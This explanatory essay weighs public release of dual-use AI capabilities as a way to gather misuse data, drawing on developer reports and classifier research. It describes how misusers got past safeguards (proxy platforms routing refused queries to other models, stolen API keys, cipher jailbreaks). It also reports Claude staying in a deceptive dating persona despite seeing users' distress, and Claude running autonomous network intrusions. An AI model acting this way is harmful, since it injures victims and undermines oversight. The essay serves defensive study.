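# Releasing dual-use AI capabilities publicly to gather misuse data for defence

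## What does it mean to release a capability in order to learn how it is misused?

A dual-use capability is an ability of an AI system that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. One example is the ability to read compiled software, since programs mostly reach users as machine code, without the source code their programmers wrote. A model that understands machine code can help a security analyst check a suspicious file for malware or find a flaw in a product before criminals do. It can also help an intruder find the same flaw and use it to break in. The analyst and the intruder may even send the model identical requests. OpenAI built a model with this skill, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for security professionals. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the risk of such capabilities depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

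Developers disagree about what to do with a capability like that. Some argue that they can build good safeguards only by releasing it, watching how people abuse it and fixing what fails. They hope to collect misuse data, which are records of real people trying to use a system for harm, including what those people asked, how they tried to get past the safeguards and what followed. OpenAI calls the general practice iterative deployment, which means releasing successive systems to the public and using what it learns from each to make the next one safer.

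The alternatives keep the general public out, at least for a while. Red-teaming is an authorised attempt to make a system or its safeguards fail, often inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the system away from real targets. Under trusted access, a developer gives the capability only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic, for example, limited its Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in 2026. In a staged release, the developer starts with weaker versions or fewer users before the full release.

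### Who can see misuse, and who can stop it

A safeguard is any measure that makes a released system harder to misuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. They add classifiers, which are separate models that label requests and answers as harmful or harmless, so that the service can block the harmful ones or pass them to a reviewer. They also monitor accounts, ban some, and ask users for proof of identity before giving them access to the riskier functions. According to SC Media, OpenAI says that it may also send a suspicious request to a less capable model, and that its human and automated reviewers consider how severe the behaviour is and whether the user has repeated it.

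Some users look for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes stacking safeguards so that an attacker must defeat every layer. Stacking protects less than the number of layers suggests if one trick defeats several of them. For example, a harmful request disguised as homework may get past both the model's own safeguards and the classifier.

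Nearly all of these measures depend on the developer running the model on machines it controls. When someone uses ChatGPT, or an app that calls the model through OpenAI's API (the interface other programs use to reach it), the company's servers handle every request and answer. The company can log them, notice that forty accounts are asking for variants of the same thing, retrain a classifier and switch it on for every user at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model on private hardware. The developer then cannot see the requests, update the copy or recall it. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further to remove its refusals.

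In a comment to the NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. If OpenAI had published the weights, the same groups could have run the models themselves without any contact with the company. OpenAI sells hosted access, so the comparison favours its business, but the technical point holds whether or not we trust OpenAI.

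There are several arrangements between a hosted service and a public download, and Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, urge realism about them. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers and other applicants, and somebody leaked them a week later. A developer that intends to publish weights can still run the model as a service first. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues for this order in video generation because the developer can watch real users during a beta test and patch the problems they expose. Once the weights are public, what the developer learns can improve only the next model.

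Even a provider that hosts its own models cannot fully monitor how they are used. Some customers have agreements under which the provider keeps none of their data. Others use the models through another company's platform, where OpenAI acknowledges that it may have less information about the user, the setting and the purpose.

### Five premises

The case for release as a way of learning rests on five premises, which OpenAI has put forward piecemeal over several years:

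1. Closed testing misses some kinds of misuse.
2. Those kinds come to light once the public uses the system.
3. The developer can see them and repair the safeguards in time.
4. The lessons carry over to later, stronger systems.
5. The harm that people suffer meanwhile is tolerable.

The conclusion needs all five, and each can fail while the other four hold.

The best-supported claim is that closed testing misses some kinds of misuse. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), a retrospective on two years of offering GPT-3 and related models through an API, OpenAI reported that its staff had prepared for risks such as political disinformation but then encountered spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. They had also capped the length of generated texts, because people behind past influence operations had written long articles. A pilot showed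 that the cap had little effect on policy violations, and the staff came to suspect that short posts were the greater risk. Two papers from outside the company give general reasons for such surprises. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that anyone who designs a test must make assumptions about how users will behave, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that users change their behaviour in response to the system.

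*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a way to narrow this gap. The developer takes real conversations with a model already in service, cuts each one off before a reply, and has the unreleased model write that reply. An automated audit then looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and estimates how common each will be. After release, the developer repeats the measurement on live traffic and compares the results with the forecast. Because the method relies on old conversations, it cannot show the requests that people will make only once they discover that the new model can fulfil them. It also requires an earlier release to supply the conversations.

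Some misusers are easier to detect in live use than others. A spammer stands out by sending thousands of similar requests, while a careful intruder can avoid notice by dividing a job into pieces that each look like routine programming. OpenAI ended its 2022 retrospective by asking what kinds of incident it might still be failing to detect, which nobody can determine from the company's own records alone.

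How quickly a developer must respond to misuse also depends on the harm. Stopping a spam campaign after a week still spares everyone the spammer had not yet reached, but a computer break-in may be over within hours of the model's first useful answer. OpenAI said in 2022 that it had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, but that it had responded more slowly to kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy.

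The premise that lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones matters most to anyone who accepts some harm now for the sake of safety later. If the lessons don't carry over, the early victims were harmed for very little benefit. OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, objects that a phase change between one model and the next can make earlier precautions stop working. In cybersecurity, for example, a developer can learn something about what criminals want from records of people asking a weak model for phishing emails, but probably not much about a model that can carry out the whole intrusion by itself.

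The argument from feedback also assumes that the harm from release is tolerable. Seger and colleagues present the argument sympathetically, but where they expect severe misuse, they think developers may have to restrict access. Their example is an AI tool for drug discovery, which would mainly benefit pharmaceutical researchers but which others could easily use to find toxins for chemical weapons. OpenAI also treats the premise as conditional. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, it wrote that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment could shift, and that it would then significantly change its plans. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, it does not deploy a model whose capabilities reach the level it labels High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, a standard that remains a matter of judgement.

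### From GPT-2 to the "continuous world"

Before OpenAI made this argument, it held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019 because it feared fake news articles, impersonation and spam (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). It released the model in stages over the following months. In 2020, it offered GPT-3 only through its API, which let it respond to abuse and narrow access again if an application proved harmful.

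By April 2023 the company was presenting release as itself a source of safety. It wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because nobody can predict all the ways people will abuse the technology, and that it wanted to base its mitigations on real misuse. *Planning for AGI and beyond* gives the more strategic reason that experience with weaker systems should reduce the number of situations in which developers have only one chance to get things right. In a statement on US Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI credited iterative deployment with much of the company's understanding of AI safety, because it allowed learning from "observed risk and misuse".

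*How we think about safety and alignment*, which OpenAI published in early March 2025, contrasts two views of AI progress. In the "discontinuous" view, AI systems go from solving toy problems to solving world-changing ones at a single moment. Developers can only practise for that moment, so they treat current systems with more caution than their apparent power calls for. OpenAI gives its GPT-2 decision as an example. The company now holds the "continuous" view, in which artificial general intelligence is one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. In this view, developers learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

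Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history and argued that the new text tips it towards release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). He had co-authored both the GPT-2 announcement and the 2022 retrospective. The 2019 documents support him on at least one point. OpenAI said then that it was releasing GPT-2 in stages so that people could assess the models and evaluate the effects after each stage, which sounds much like learning from one system before releasing the next. The larger change since then is in the default. In 2019 OpenAI waited until it had some confidence before it released more, whereas on the continuous view a developer that waits misses what it could have learned from release.

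OpenAI's recent practice is more guarded than the doctrine suggests. In April 2026 it wrote, "We learn the most by putting these systems into the world carefully," and in the same announcement it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 2026, the company says its precautions start well before any outsider has access, with sandboxes during research, and alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use.

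Release also earns money. When OpenAI put GPT-3 behind an API, it gave two motives: the API would make it easier to respond to misuse, and the income would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. In 2022 it acknowledged that more powerful systems will often take longer to evaluate, at the cost of immediate profit. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* lists the incentive to deploy quickly as one factor that worsens the shortcomings of testing before release. This doesn't refute the argument from learning, but outsiders would struggle to tell a company that opened an API for the revenue from one that opened it for the data. The company that profits from release also holds most of the records needed to check what it learned. In its 2022 retrospective, OpenAI was still only "exploring opportunities" to share statistics on safety incidents.

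### What a release yields

A developer learns at least four different things from a release, though people on both sides of the dispute tend to treat them as one.

One thing developers can learn from a release is what people want to do with the capability, such as generate medical spam or racist role-play. A large and varied public reveals uses that employees have trouble anticipating, because employees start from the harms that already worry them.

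A developer can also learn how people attack safeguards, including which jailbreaks they use and how they adapt when one stops working. Skill and persistence matter more than variety for this, and a developer can hire skilled people. Public release adds more attackers, more time, and motives that paid testers may lack.

A developer can hardly calibrate a misuse classifier without data on harmless requests, although these are not strictly misuse data. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 90% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flag 9,999 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the requests it flags would be harmless. Even if the developer cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, the classifier would still flag about 1,000 harmless requests. The same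 problem arises wherever misuse is rare, so the developer needs to measure the false alarm rate on requests from real users. It can sometimes do this before releasing a new capability, by running the new classifier on an older model's traffic without blocking anything, but this misses the harmless uses that only the new capability makes possible.

The last kind of evidence is of actual harm, which is much scarcer than evidence of attempts. A developer's logs don't show what happens after an answer leaves its service. Victims, banks, police and security firms may find out whether a phishing email fooled anyone or generated code worked against a real target, but the developer may never hear. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that its internal studies of social impact had often "raised more questions than answers". An open-weight release can also produce evidence of harm, since this evidence does not depend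 on logs, but the developer then has only outside reports. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 after observing no significant misuse of the smaller versions, which anyone could download and run without OpenAI seeing how they were used.

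## What has public use shown developers that their own testing had not?

In 2022, OpenAI looked back on the medical spam and racist role-play that people had produced with GPT-3, and wrote that it had either not anticipated such uses or had anticipated them without expecting them to be so common. A developer that fails to anticipate a misuse needs more imagination or more varied testers. If it anticipates the misuse but underestimates how common it will be, it needs data on how often people do it, which testers cannot provide because they try what they are asked to try. OpenAI did not say which mistake it had made in each case.

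OpenAI may not have needed a public release to learn the most specific lesson of 2022, that capping the length of GPT-3's answers did little to prevent violations. It explored long-form writing with a small number of customers, and that limited trial was enough to cast doubt on the safeguard. The trial could not show what propagandists would do, since they were presumably not among those customers.

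OpenAI also found that academic test sets did not match what it saw in public use. Some tested for a single narrow bias, such as gender stereotypes about occupations. Others used multiple-choice questions, although real users ask for free text. Others left out types of output that OpenAI had found were associated with misuse, such as erotic content.

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, offer a more exact way to describe what a test has missed. (Sastry worked at OpenAI.) They divide the study of misuse into three stages:

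- **Plausibility:** can the system do the harmful thing at all, even once?
- **Performance:** how well, how reliably and how cheaply does it do so, compared with the other tools available to a criminal?
- **Observed use:** do people actually use it for this?

Developers can study plausibility and performance before release. For observed use, Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking what people use the system for, who they are and how often they use it. In their hypothetical example, researchers worry that terrorists will ask a model for new chemical weapons, but the terrorists use it to plan the timing and logistics of an attack. They also describe how US government analysts in the 1980s feared that the Soviets would break into American networks if encryption source code became public, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities.

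In most cases that developers published in 2025 and 2026, as in these examples, somebody had already thought of the harm, but the developer did not know who would attempt it or which part they would want help with.

### Propagandists and their paperwork

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Iranian group had placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines. The Russian operators ran a sham research institute in Latin America, and much of their work there seemed intended to damage Ukraine's reputation. The institute's local employees apparently did not know they were working for a Russian group. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and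 in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign material.

OpenAI had described something similar in February. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. According to Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026), the model refused but later helped polish status reports on the same campaign. OpenAI also learned about the wider effort behind it, which involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

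OpenAI had studied machine-written propaganda since GPT-2, so it had foreseen the harm about as well as a developer can. But it had worried about people using the model to write propaganda, and these operators used it for office work. A test that counts how often the model refuses to write propaganda would miss this use. It is hard to see how OpenAI could have changed the model to prevent it, because any office might want help with a progress report. In the October case, OpenAI banned the accounts and gave information to the authorities.

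OpenAI's logs cannot show whether the operators wrote their propaganda by hand or with another developer's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that such groups may use different models at different stages. Investigators can sometimes start from the published material instead. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposedly Israeli think tank that accounts in Russia were promoting. The campaign seems to have reached only small audiences.

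### A fraud that no single conversation revealed

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a fraud that the company could hardly have recognised by reading one conversation at a time. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps advertised as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were personas played by Anthropic's model, Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.4 million messages. Users paid to keep chatting, and the studio kept real people available to make video calls when users grew suspicious.

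Each conversation looked like ordinary companion role-play, with no sign of the payments or the deception, so a tester who sent Claude the same prompts would probably have found nothing wrong. Anthropic also found that in a few of the conversations it sampled, including some in which users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character anyway. A closed test could have caught this failure, because a tester could have played a distressed user.

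In 2025, Anthropic had already found a Telegram bot that wrote dating messages for romance scammers, and it says the new case involved no novel technique of misuse. The new case differed in its much larger scale and in how the studio divided the work among several companies' models. Anthropic does not explain how it first noticed the studio, though most of the accounts came through Chinese proxy networks that its general checks for abusive accounts often catch. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared what it knew with Apple, Google and other AI companies.

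### Biologists with plausible grant applications

Five of Anthropic's September cases concern biology. David Stiefel, who directs the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biological programmes, argues in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that the cases move the debate from hypothetical risks to "dangerous activities people have already tried to do". He is encouraged that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts and used them to improve its safeguards. Stiefel has no separate evidence about these cases, and in its own account Anthropic is more hesitant than he is about both the danger and the disruption.

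Anthropic calls the people involved working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. Valid vaccine research and weapons work can look the same from the outside, and Anthropic had told readers that it could not determine whether this research was legitimate. The New York Times nonetheless gave its article a dramatic headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

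In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. The application suggested that civilians would do the work at a military research institute. This combination led Anthropic to investigate, and it found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and later changed the platform to send questions Claude would refuse to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the platform's developer had described it as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

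In another case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers had confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic estimated that these gave mostly clerical help. A customer of a separate reseller got much more help from a strong model, Claude Opus 5, which drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers let this through because the proposal focused on weakening the virus. They also did little to stop two researchers who were studying and redesigning toxins. Anthropic had designed the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, and these were professionals working on new compounds.

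Tests before release gave Anthropic some evidence of what its models could do in biology, but they could not reveal whether anyone with access to a laboratory would seek the models' help, or that such people would come through resellers and ask for help with grant applications. The cases changed Anthropic's view of the likely user. It banned the accounts, used its findings in its safeguards and concluded that it could safely offer advanced biological capabilities only to users it had vetted.

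But Anthropic gives a different reason for the stronger restrictions it had already put on newer models, most notably Claude Fable 5. Evaluations had clearly shown that older models could not meaningfully assist sophisticated biological research. The company could no longer say the same of newer ones, so it restricted a wide range of biology questions as a precaution. On this account, the change in test results justified the restrictions even without proof that anyone was misusing the models to make a weapon.

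The five cases also give little idea of how common such work is. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential.

### Intruders who let the model work

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) later explained that the campaign stood out because Claude did much more than give advice. The group had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting the model write and run programs, to freely available security-testing software. Claude then explored networks, used the passwords and keys it found, and decided what to try next, while people set the overall direction and controlled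 the final removal of data. The group broke into government and critical-infrastructure systems in several countries.

Guru and colleagues compared this campaign with others in a set of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards had flagged some of the accounts, and the company's investigators had found others. The researchers matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, and scored its risk from 0 to 100.

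GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score after using 30 techniques. The median account used 16, but several accounts with low risk scores used more than 30. The campaign was unusual because the software around the model let the model link many steps together with little human help. The catalogue had no entry for this, so counting techniques missed it. Anthropic devised the risk score itself, and Claude graded one component, the attackers' technical skill. But when Guru and colleagues removed that component, the six highest-ranked accounts stayed in the same order.

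A developer that tested Claude on one technique at a time might also have missed the danger. But testers could have discovered it without real victims by connecting Claude Code to the same software and running it on a dummy network. Such a test would not have shown them that a capable group was already doing this to governments. After the attacks, Anthropic expanded its classifiers and began developing ways to detect long chains of autonomous actions. It also introduced real-time blocking of prohibited cyber activity on its most capable models, and sent riskier work that defenders might also need through a programme that verifies users.

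Attackers with fewer resources were moving toward similar methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) had already described large-scale extortion with Claude Code and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that every class of attacker it had investigated was working much as GTG-1002 had.

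A French-speaking activist targeted European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist ran the whole month-long campaign on stolen API keys, the secret codes a provider uses to identify paying customers. The activist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' real owners, so the activity appeared under their names. Red-teamers who test only the model cannot find this weakness, because it lies in how customers store their keys.

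Google can see some misuse that doesn't involve its own model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on activity in Gemini and on the work of Mandiant, Google's security business, which investigates break-ins. It describes Google's first case of an attacker using a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker, that Google believed was developed with AI. Google says that the attacker planned to use it widely and that its discovery "may have prevented that from happening". Both the role of AI and the prevention are Google's judgements. Still, investigating break-ins has an advantage over relying on a developer's logs, because investigators can find signs of AI use whichever model the attacker chose, including an open-weight one.

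### The cases nobody sees

Developers know only about the misusers they catch, and they choose which of those to describe publicly. Goldstein and Sastry point out that conclusions drawn from detected cases will be biased if undetected cases differ systematically from them.

The study of 832 accounts shows how much changes in detection could affect the results. Guru and colleagues selected these accounts from a larger set of banned ones because they contained enough detail to classify. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Suppose that half of all attackers were in this higher-risk group throughout, and that Anthropic always caught 10% of the others. If it caught 5% of the higher-risk attackers in the first half and just under 13% in the second, their share of the caught accounts would rise from 33% to 56% without any change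 in the attackers. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also saw requests shift from writing malware towards work inside networks that the attackers had already entered. This suggests a real change, but the evidence comes from the same selected accounts.

Careful attackers have good reasons to avoid a monitored service, or to use it only for the parts of a job that look harmless. Besides the biology platform that diverted questions Claude would refuse, Anthropic found a developer of Chinese electronic-warfare software who ran a private model alongside Claude. A group in Yemen that was using Claude to write missile-guidance software had already built simulation tools that would work without it. By contrast, one of the data thieves Anthropic caught had exposed his own server's address and uploaded material to a public website from inside a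 victim's system. Records of detected misuse therefore probably overrepresent careless people. Anthropic regards openly stated malice as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated.

Developers choose what to publish. Anthropic says that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. It also has an interest in some of the conclusions. In the same publication, it accuses seven Chinese AI labs of covertly copying Claude's abilities. In the biology section, it recommends vetted access and retaining user data, which suit a company that hosts its own models. These interests don't make the findings false, but they could affect which cases the public hears about.

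The companies' accounts also differ. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described groups adding AI to their existing ways of working. A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a "new operational phase" in which attackers were deploying malware that used AI to change its behaviour while it ran. Different attackers may prefer different models, or the companies may be looking for different things, but outsiders cannot tell which without shared data.

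The National (2026) quotes an unnamed user of X who complained that Anthropic makes claims "that cannot be verified". One anonymous post is weak evidence of what specialists think, and the complaint fits Anthropic's biology cases better than its cyber cases. For many of the cyber cases, Anthropic lists internet addresses and other traces that security teams can look for in their own records. Microsoft had also published a report in July 2026 on one of the methods used by a Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report. For the biology cases, Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions and countries, partly because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm, which is sensible but leaves outsiders with almost nothing to check.

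Checking individual cases would still not reveal how much misuse a developer misses. In 2024, Goldstein and Sastry noted that no third party yet verified whether AI companies would catch particular kinds of misuse. An auditor could test this by secretly sending known examples of misuse through the service and counting how many the developer noticed.

A single case of misuse, if its details hold up, can show that somebody thought the system worth trying for a particular harmful purpose, which no test before release can show. To work out how common that misuse is, a developer needs many more cases and an estimate of how many it missed. Finding no cases may only mean that the developer's monitoring does not work.

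An observed case also doesn't show how much the model helped, because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without it. The group in Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers on a guided rocket, which it test-fired. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the group's members were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Researchers would need to compare Claude with other tools to find out whether it brought the group closer to a working weapon. That comparison belongs to the performance stage of Goldstein and Sastry's framework.

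Observed use may also be a poor guide to what people will do with later models. Apart from one case of covert copying, none of Anthropic's September cases involved its most powerful models, the Fable and Mythos classes. But there are signs that some criminals expect more from stronger systems. A Russian-speaking group stole API keys from one AI vendor, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It was trying, unsuccessfully, to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released.

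## How does observed misuse become a safeguard?

A developer that finds misuse in its logs can ban the accounts at once, but a ban does not stop other people from trying the same thing. To stop them, the developer has to use its records to detect the misuse in new conversations, usually by retraining a classifier. It stores conversations, flags the suspicious ones, groups them by similarity and has people review them. It then writes or revises a rule, labels examples by that rule and retrains the classifier on them. Before switching on the new version, the developer checks how many harmless requests it would block. The developer repeats this process as attackers adapt.

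### Finding the cases

Software screens conversations first, because no staff could read millions of them a day. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a case study from Google DeepMind, describes screening with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text and need little compute. Google DeepMind wanted such monitors for cyber misuse because it judged that training a model to refuse harmful requests is not yet robust enough.

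A single conversation often gives reviewers too little information to judge, as with the dating-app chats. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says it focuses on patterns in a person's behaviour rather than isolated exchanges.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic looks for such patterns. A model summarises each conversation, for instance in a sentence about what the user wanted. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers and uses these to group similar summaries. The model then writes a title and description for each group, which an analyst can browse without reading the conversations. To test the system, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a service with 10 million conversations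 a day could group them all for about $4,900 a day at the same rate.

When Anthropic uses Clio to study ordinary use, the system discards groups of conversations that come from only a few accounts, and a model removes summaries that contain private details. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops both protections and can trace a group back to individual accounts, though only a few authorised employees may see the results. One such investigation found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to a spam network, and Anthropic banned them after employees investigated.

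Clio is suited to finding misuse repeated across many accounts. Tamkin and colleagues say it is "not useful" for finding a single example of extreme misuse, because it only identifies patterns across many conversations. They treat the groups of conversations it finds as leads to investigate, and Anthropic does not automatically ban anyone based on them.

### Deciding what counts as misuse

Reviewers may agree that a conversation looks bad and still disagree about which rule it breaks. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI dealt with this when it built its moderation classifier, which detects content such as hate, violence and self-harm. OpenAI split each category into finer ones, so that a threat against an ethnic group was labelled differently from hate speech quoted in order to criticise it. When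 the instructions were vague, labellers relied on their own judgement, and the classifier learned poorly from their inconsistent labels. OpenAI therefore held regular sessions to settle borderline cases and rewrote the instructions afterwards.

It also had to check the labellers' work. Overall accuracy was a poor measure because nearly all samples were harmless, so someone who labelled everything harmless would have scored almost perfectly. Instead, for each category, auditors checked ten samples that people had labelled as undesired and ten that the classifier had rated as probably undesired.

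Finding enough samples to label was also difficult. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats. Markov and colleagues used active learning, which uses the current classifier to help choose what people label next. They sent people some samples that the classifier scored as probably harmful, some with uncertain scores, and some chosen at random.

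Researchers compared active learning with purely random selection over three rounds, each time choosing about 2,000 samples from 500,000 in OpenAI's production traffic (real requests to its service). About 40% of the samples chosen by active learning deserved at least one undesired-content label, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. For hateful threats, the rates were 0.67% and 0.03%. At those rates, a batch of 2,000 would contain about 13 hateful threats with active learning and probably one or none with random selection.

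In the same study, Markov and colleagues measured how much the production traffic helped. They trained the classifier on about 90,000 public examples, then added 69,000 synthetic ones, and then 60,000 labelled samples from production. They tested each version on other production samples. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the classifier finds more of the harmful samples with fewer false alarms.

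| Training data | Self-harm | Hateful content | Extremely graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public examples | 0.063 | 0.417 | 0.165 |
| Public and synthetic | 0.086 | 0.551 | 0.093 |
| Public, synthetic and production | 0.621 | 0.843 | 0.443 |

This is some of the best published evidence that developers can learn things from real use that they cannot easily learn elsewhere. The last version had more data as well as better data, but the synthetic examples had added even more data and done little to improve the self-harm score. OpenAI also got some of the benefit without labels. Adding 100,000 unlabelled production samples to the public examples, using a technique that makes a classifier less sensitive to a text's source, raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281.

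The result may not carry over to dual-use capabilities, though. Someone labelling a racist threat can usually recognise it from the text, but when a security analyst and an intruder send identical requests, more labels won't help unless they draw on other information, such as the account's history. The rule can also be too narrow. Anthropic had aimed its biology classifier at novices, so more examples could not have stopped the two toxin researchers unless Anthropic had also changed the rule.

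### Retraining on a few examples

In 2022 OpenAI needed tens of thousands of labelled samples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer could defend against six known types of jailbreak, such as writing a harmful request in a cipher, after seeing only one successful example of each. A language model wrote 1,000 variants of each example, aimed at different harmful requests, and the researchers retrained a classifier on these variants and harmless conversations.

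The classifier was tested on inputs to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral. It cut the average success rate of new attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions of the attacks, such as those using a different cipher, the factor was more than 15. Generating more variants improved the defence greatly, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

These numbers are impressive for one example, but Peng and colleagues assumed the hardest part of the work, which is recognising a successful jailbreak. The provider does this only after the answer has gone out, so the first attackers get what they asked for. That may be tolerable if they need weeks of answers to do any damage, but much less so if one answer is enough. The researchers also chose the altered attacks themselves, whereas a real attacker can keep trying until something gets past the updated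 classifier.

Companies now use the method in production, according to *Rapid Poison* (2026), including as part of ASL-3, the protections Anthropic applies to models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons. The same paper shows that attackers can corrupt the training examples, so that the classifier blocks harmless requests or lets harmful ones through. Developers who train on attackers' inputs therefore have to check those examples for tampering.

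*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) later addressed some of what Peng and colleagues left out. It found that detectors trained only once eventually fail as attacks change, but that universal jailbreaks changed slowly enough for a detector to keep up by continually retraining on its own judgements. To find new jailbreaks, Piet, Chow and colleagues tested whether a prompt could get a model to answer requests already known to be harmful, rather than relying on how the prompt looked.

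*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) describes a defence that doesn't require retraining. The defender stores examples of how to handle an attack, and software adds the most relevant ones to the model's instructions when a similar request arrives. In simulated attacks on three families of open-weight models, four stored examples brought the attacks' average success rate below 10%. A developer could use a similar method as a stopgap while it retrains its model.

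*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a commercial classifier that AI agents update after each confirmed failure. One agent writes pairs of harmful and harmless examples modelled on the failure. Another screens them and concentrates on those that the current classifier gets wrong. A third retrains the classifier, diagnoses the result and decides what to do next. Models now do much of the work that OpenAI gave to human labellers in 2022, and they may build a large synthetic training set from a single real failure.

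### Checking what else the classifier blocks

Each pair includes a harmless example because a classifier can easily learn the wrong pattern. Markov and colleagues report that an early version of OpenAI's classifier labelled the words "black women" as hateful with high confidence. They reduced the problem by writing sentences that applied the same insulting words to groups of people and to objects such as blankets, so that the classifier had to learn which combinations were hateful.

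Anthropic used Clio to look for mistakes its misuse classifiers made in live traffic. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating for each group of conversations with how often the classifiers had flagged that group. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, programmers asking about networks, and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They had also failed to flag some concerning conversations, including many that translated sexually explicit text. The comparison treated Claude's ratings as correct, so it would not reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers shared.

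A developer can always catch more misuse by blocking more requests, so it is hard to tell whether a classifier has improved without knowing how many harmless requests it blocks. Peng and colleagues controlled for this by adjusting their retrained classifier until it refused about as many harmless requests as the original had. But they took the harmless training examples from the same public collection of chats that they used to count refusals, and they acknowledge that this probably made the result look better.

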